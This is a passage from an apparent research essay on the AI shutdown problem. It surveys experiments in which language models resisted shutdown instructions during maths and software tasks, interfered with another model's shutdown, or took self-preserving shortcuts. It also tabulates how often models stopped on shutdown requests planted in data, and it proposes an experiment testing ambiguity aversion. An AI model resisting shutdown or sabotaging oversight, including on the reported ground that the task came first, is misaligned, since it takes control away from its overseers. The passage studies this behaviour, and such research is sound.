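In the best-known shutdown experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down (described in Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

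An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over any other cut its rate to 2 per cent. However, Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's rate rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter prompting. The difference may come from where the instruction appeared. Benavoli and colleagues note that most models resisted more when it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

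Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025). They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem. Even a harmless attempt to save work counted as non-compliance, so their rates aren't comparable with Palisade's. Gemini complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs with the original instructions, in 84 per cent when told in advance to allow shutdown, and in 100 per cent when told that shutdown took precedence and how to comply. It still complied every time when told that a newer model would replace it. When the shutdown came after the model had finished the maths, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all complied every time. The team concluded that the models had resisted because their instructions conflicted, although they didn't rule out a mild preference for survival.

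A small replication, BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, is consistent with this. In it, o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none with clearer instructions.

Commenters on the DeepMind post objected that a model which resists shutdown to finish its task is behaving as the theory predicts, and that clear instructions merely outweigh the incentive to resist. This seems right but incomplete. Thornley's agents also resist because they can achieve more by running, and an agent with nothing left to do would give up nothing to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. But the theory concerns an agent's own goals, and these experiments can't distinguish acting on such goals from trying to follow two conflicting instructions. In a third of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply with the original instructions, it raised the possibility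 that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

Thorstad also objects that the maths task involved no serious harm, that it was only one task, and that the problem lay largely with Grok 4. The last point holds only for the runs with clearer instructions, since without those instructions three models resisted in most runs.

Later studies have used a wider range of tasks. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven workplace tasks, such as finishing an analysis before a machine was due to shut down. In 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), the models took the kind of shortcut that theorists associate with self-preservation or gaining resources. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these runs. Blocking the approved way of finishing the task raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Stressing the importance of success had no comparable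 effect.

Task completion may not explain every case. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a Google DeepMind finding that sabotage for self-preservation almost vanished when prompts didn't emphasise goals. It also reports a study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz whose prompts left out that emphasis, in which Gemini 3 Flash interfered in 99.7 per cent of trials with the shutdown of another model with which its past interactions had been positive.

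*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026), the largest of these experiments, tests newer models and varies whether they can check who is asking. It inserts shutdown requests into records of software work and asks seven models to respond. In the main runs, the models could verify the request's signature. Across 63,000 tests, the overall non-compliance rate was 0.8 to 3.6 per cent, depending on the source of the tasks. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The last column shows how often a model wrongly stopped because of a request planted in a file or other data it was reading.

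| Model | Non-compliance, request verifiable | Non-compliance, request not verifiable | Stops on 32 planted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Doubt about the request clearly matters, and models called the request suspicious in 38.6 per cent of the non-compliant responses in the main Terminal-Bench runs. But doubt doesn't explain every case, because some models confirmed the signature and still carried on, often saying that the task came first.

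These results don't show ambiguity aversion, because verification raises the probability that a request is genuine as well as narrowing the range of probabilities. Suppose obeying is worth 10 if the request is genuine and 0 if it is fake, and ignoring it is worth 0 if it is genuine and 10 if it is fake. If the probability that it is genuine lies between 0.2 and 0.6, the midpoint agent values obeying at 4 and ignoring at 6, while the maxmin agent values obeying at 2 and ignoring at 4. Both agents ignore the request until they have verified it, and then obey.

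### How to test for ambiguity aversion at the button

In the shutdown experiments above, the shutdown is imminent or the request has already arrived, so the model has no range of shutdown probabilities to consider. A direct test would keep the midpoint of the range fixed and vary its width. The experimenters could tell the model that the chance of a shutdown before it finishes is exactly 0.25 in some runs and somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4 in others. They would then let it lower the chance to 0.05 by giving up points or working time. Explicitly permitting this would remove the conflict between instructions.

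The experimenters would raise the cost until the model refused, then find the single press probability at which it would accept the same highest cost as it did for the range. They would not need to know how much the model values running. A maxmin agent would match the range with 0.4, the smooth-ambiguity agent from the earlier comparison with about 0.34, and an expected-utility agent that used the midpoint with 0.25. An agent following Bewley's rule with inertia would match it with 0.1 if Leave were the status quo. The multiplier agent would also match it with 0.25 despite its caution, so the test would not detect distrust that applies equally to known and unknown odds.

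The experimenters would need several comparisons to interpret the answer. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, calls it an open question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable, so the experimenters should first check whether the model will give up anything to prevent shutdown when the odds are exact. They should repeat the choice with a power cut that destroys the same amount of work but leaves the model running, to separate aversion to shutdown from aversion to losing work. They should also reword the question, change the numbers, and make the effect of prevention ambiguous instead. This last change should make a maxmin agent less willing to give something up for prevention.

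A second stage could test whether the model keeps to its plans. The experimenters would give it the documented false-alarm rate and a range for faults, ask what it would do if someone requested a shutdown, and later send the request in the same run. In other runs, they would send the request without first asking for a plan, since a model that has just stated a plan may follow it only for consistency.
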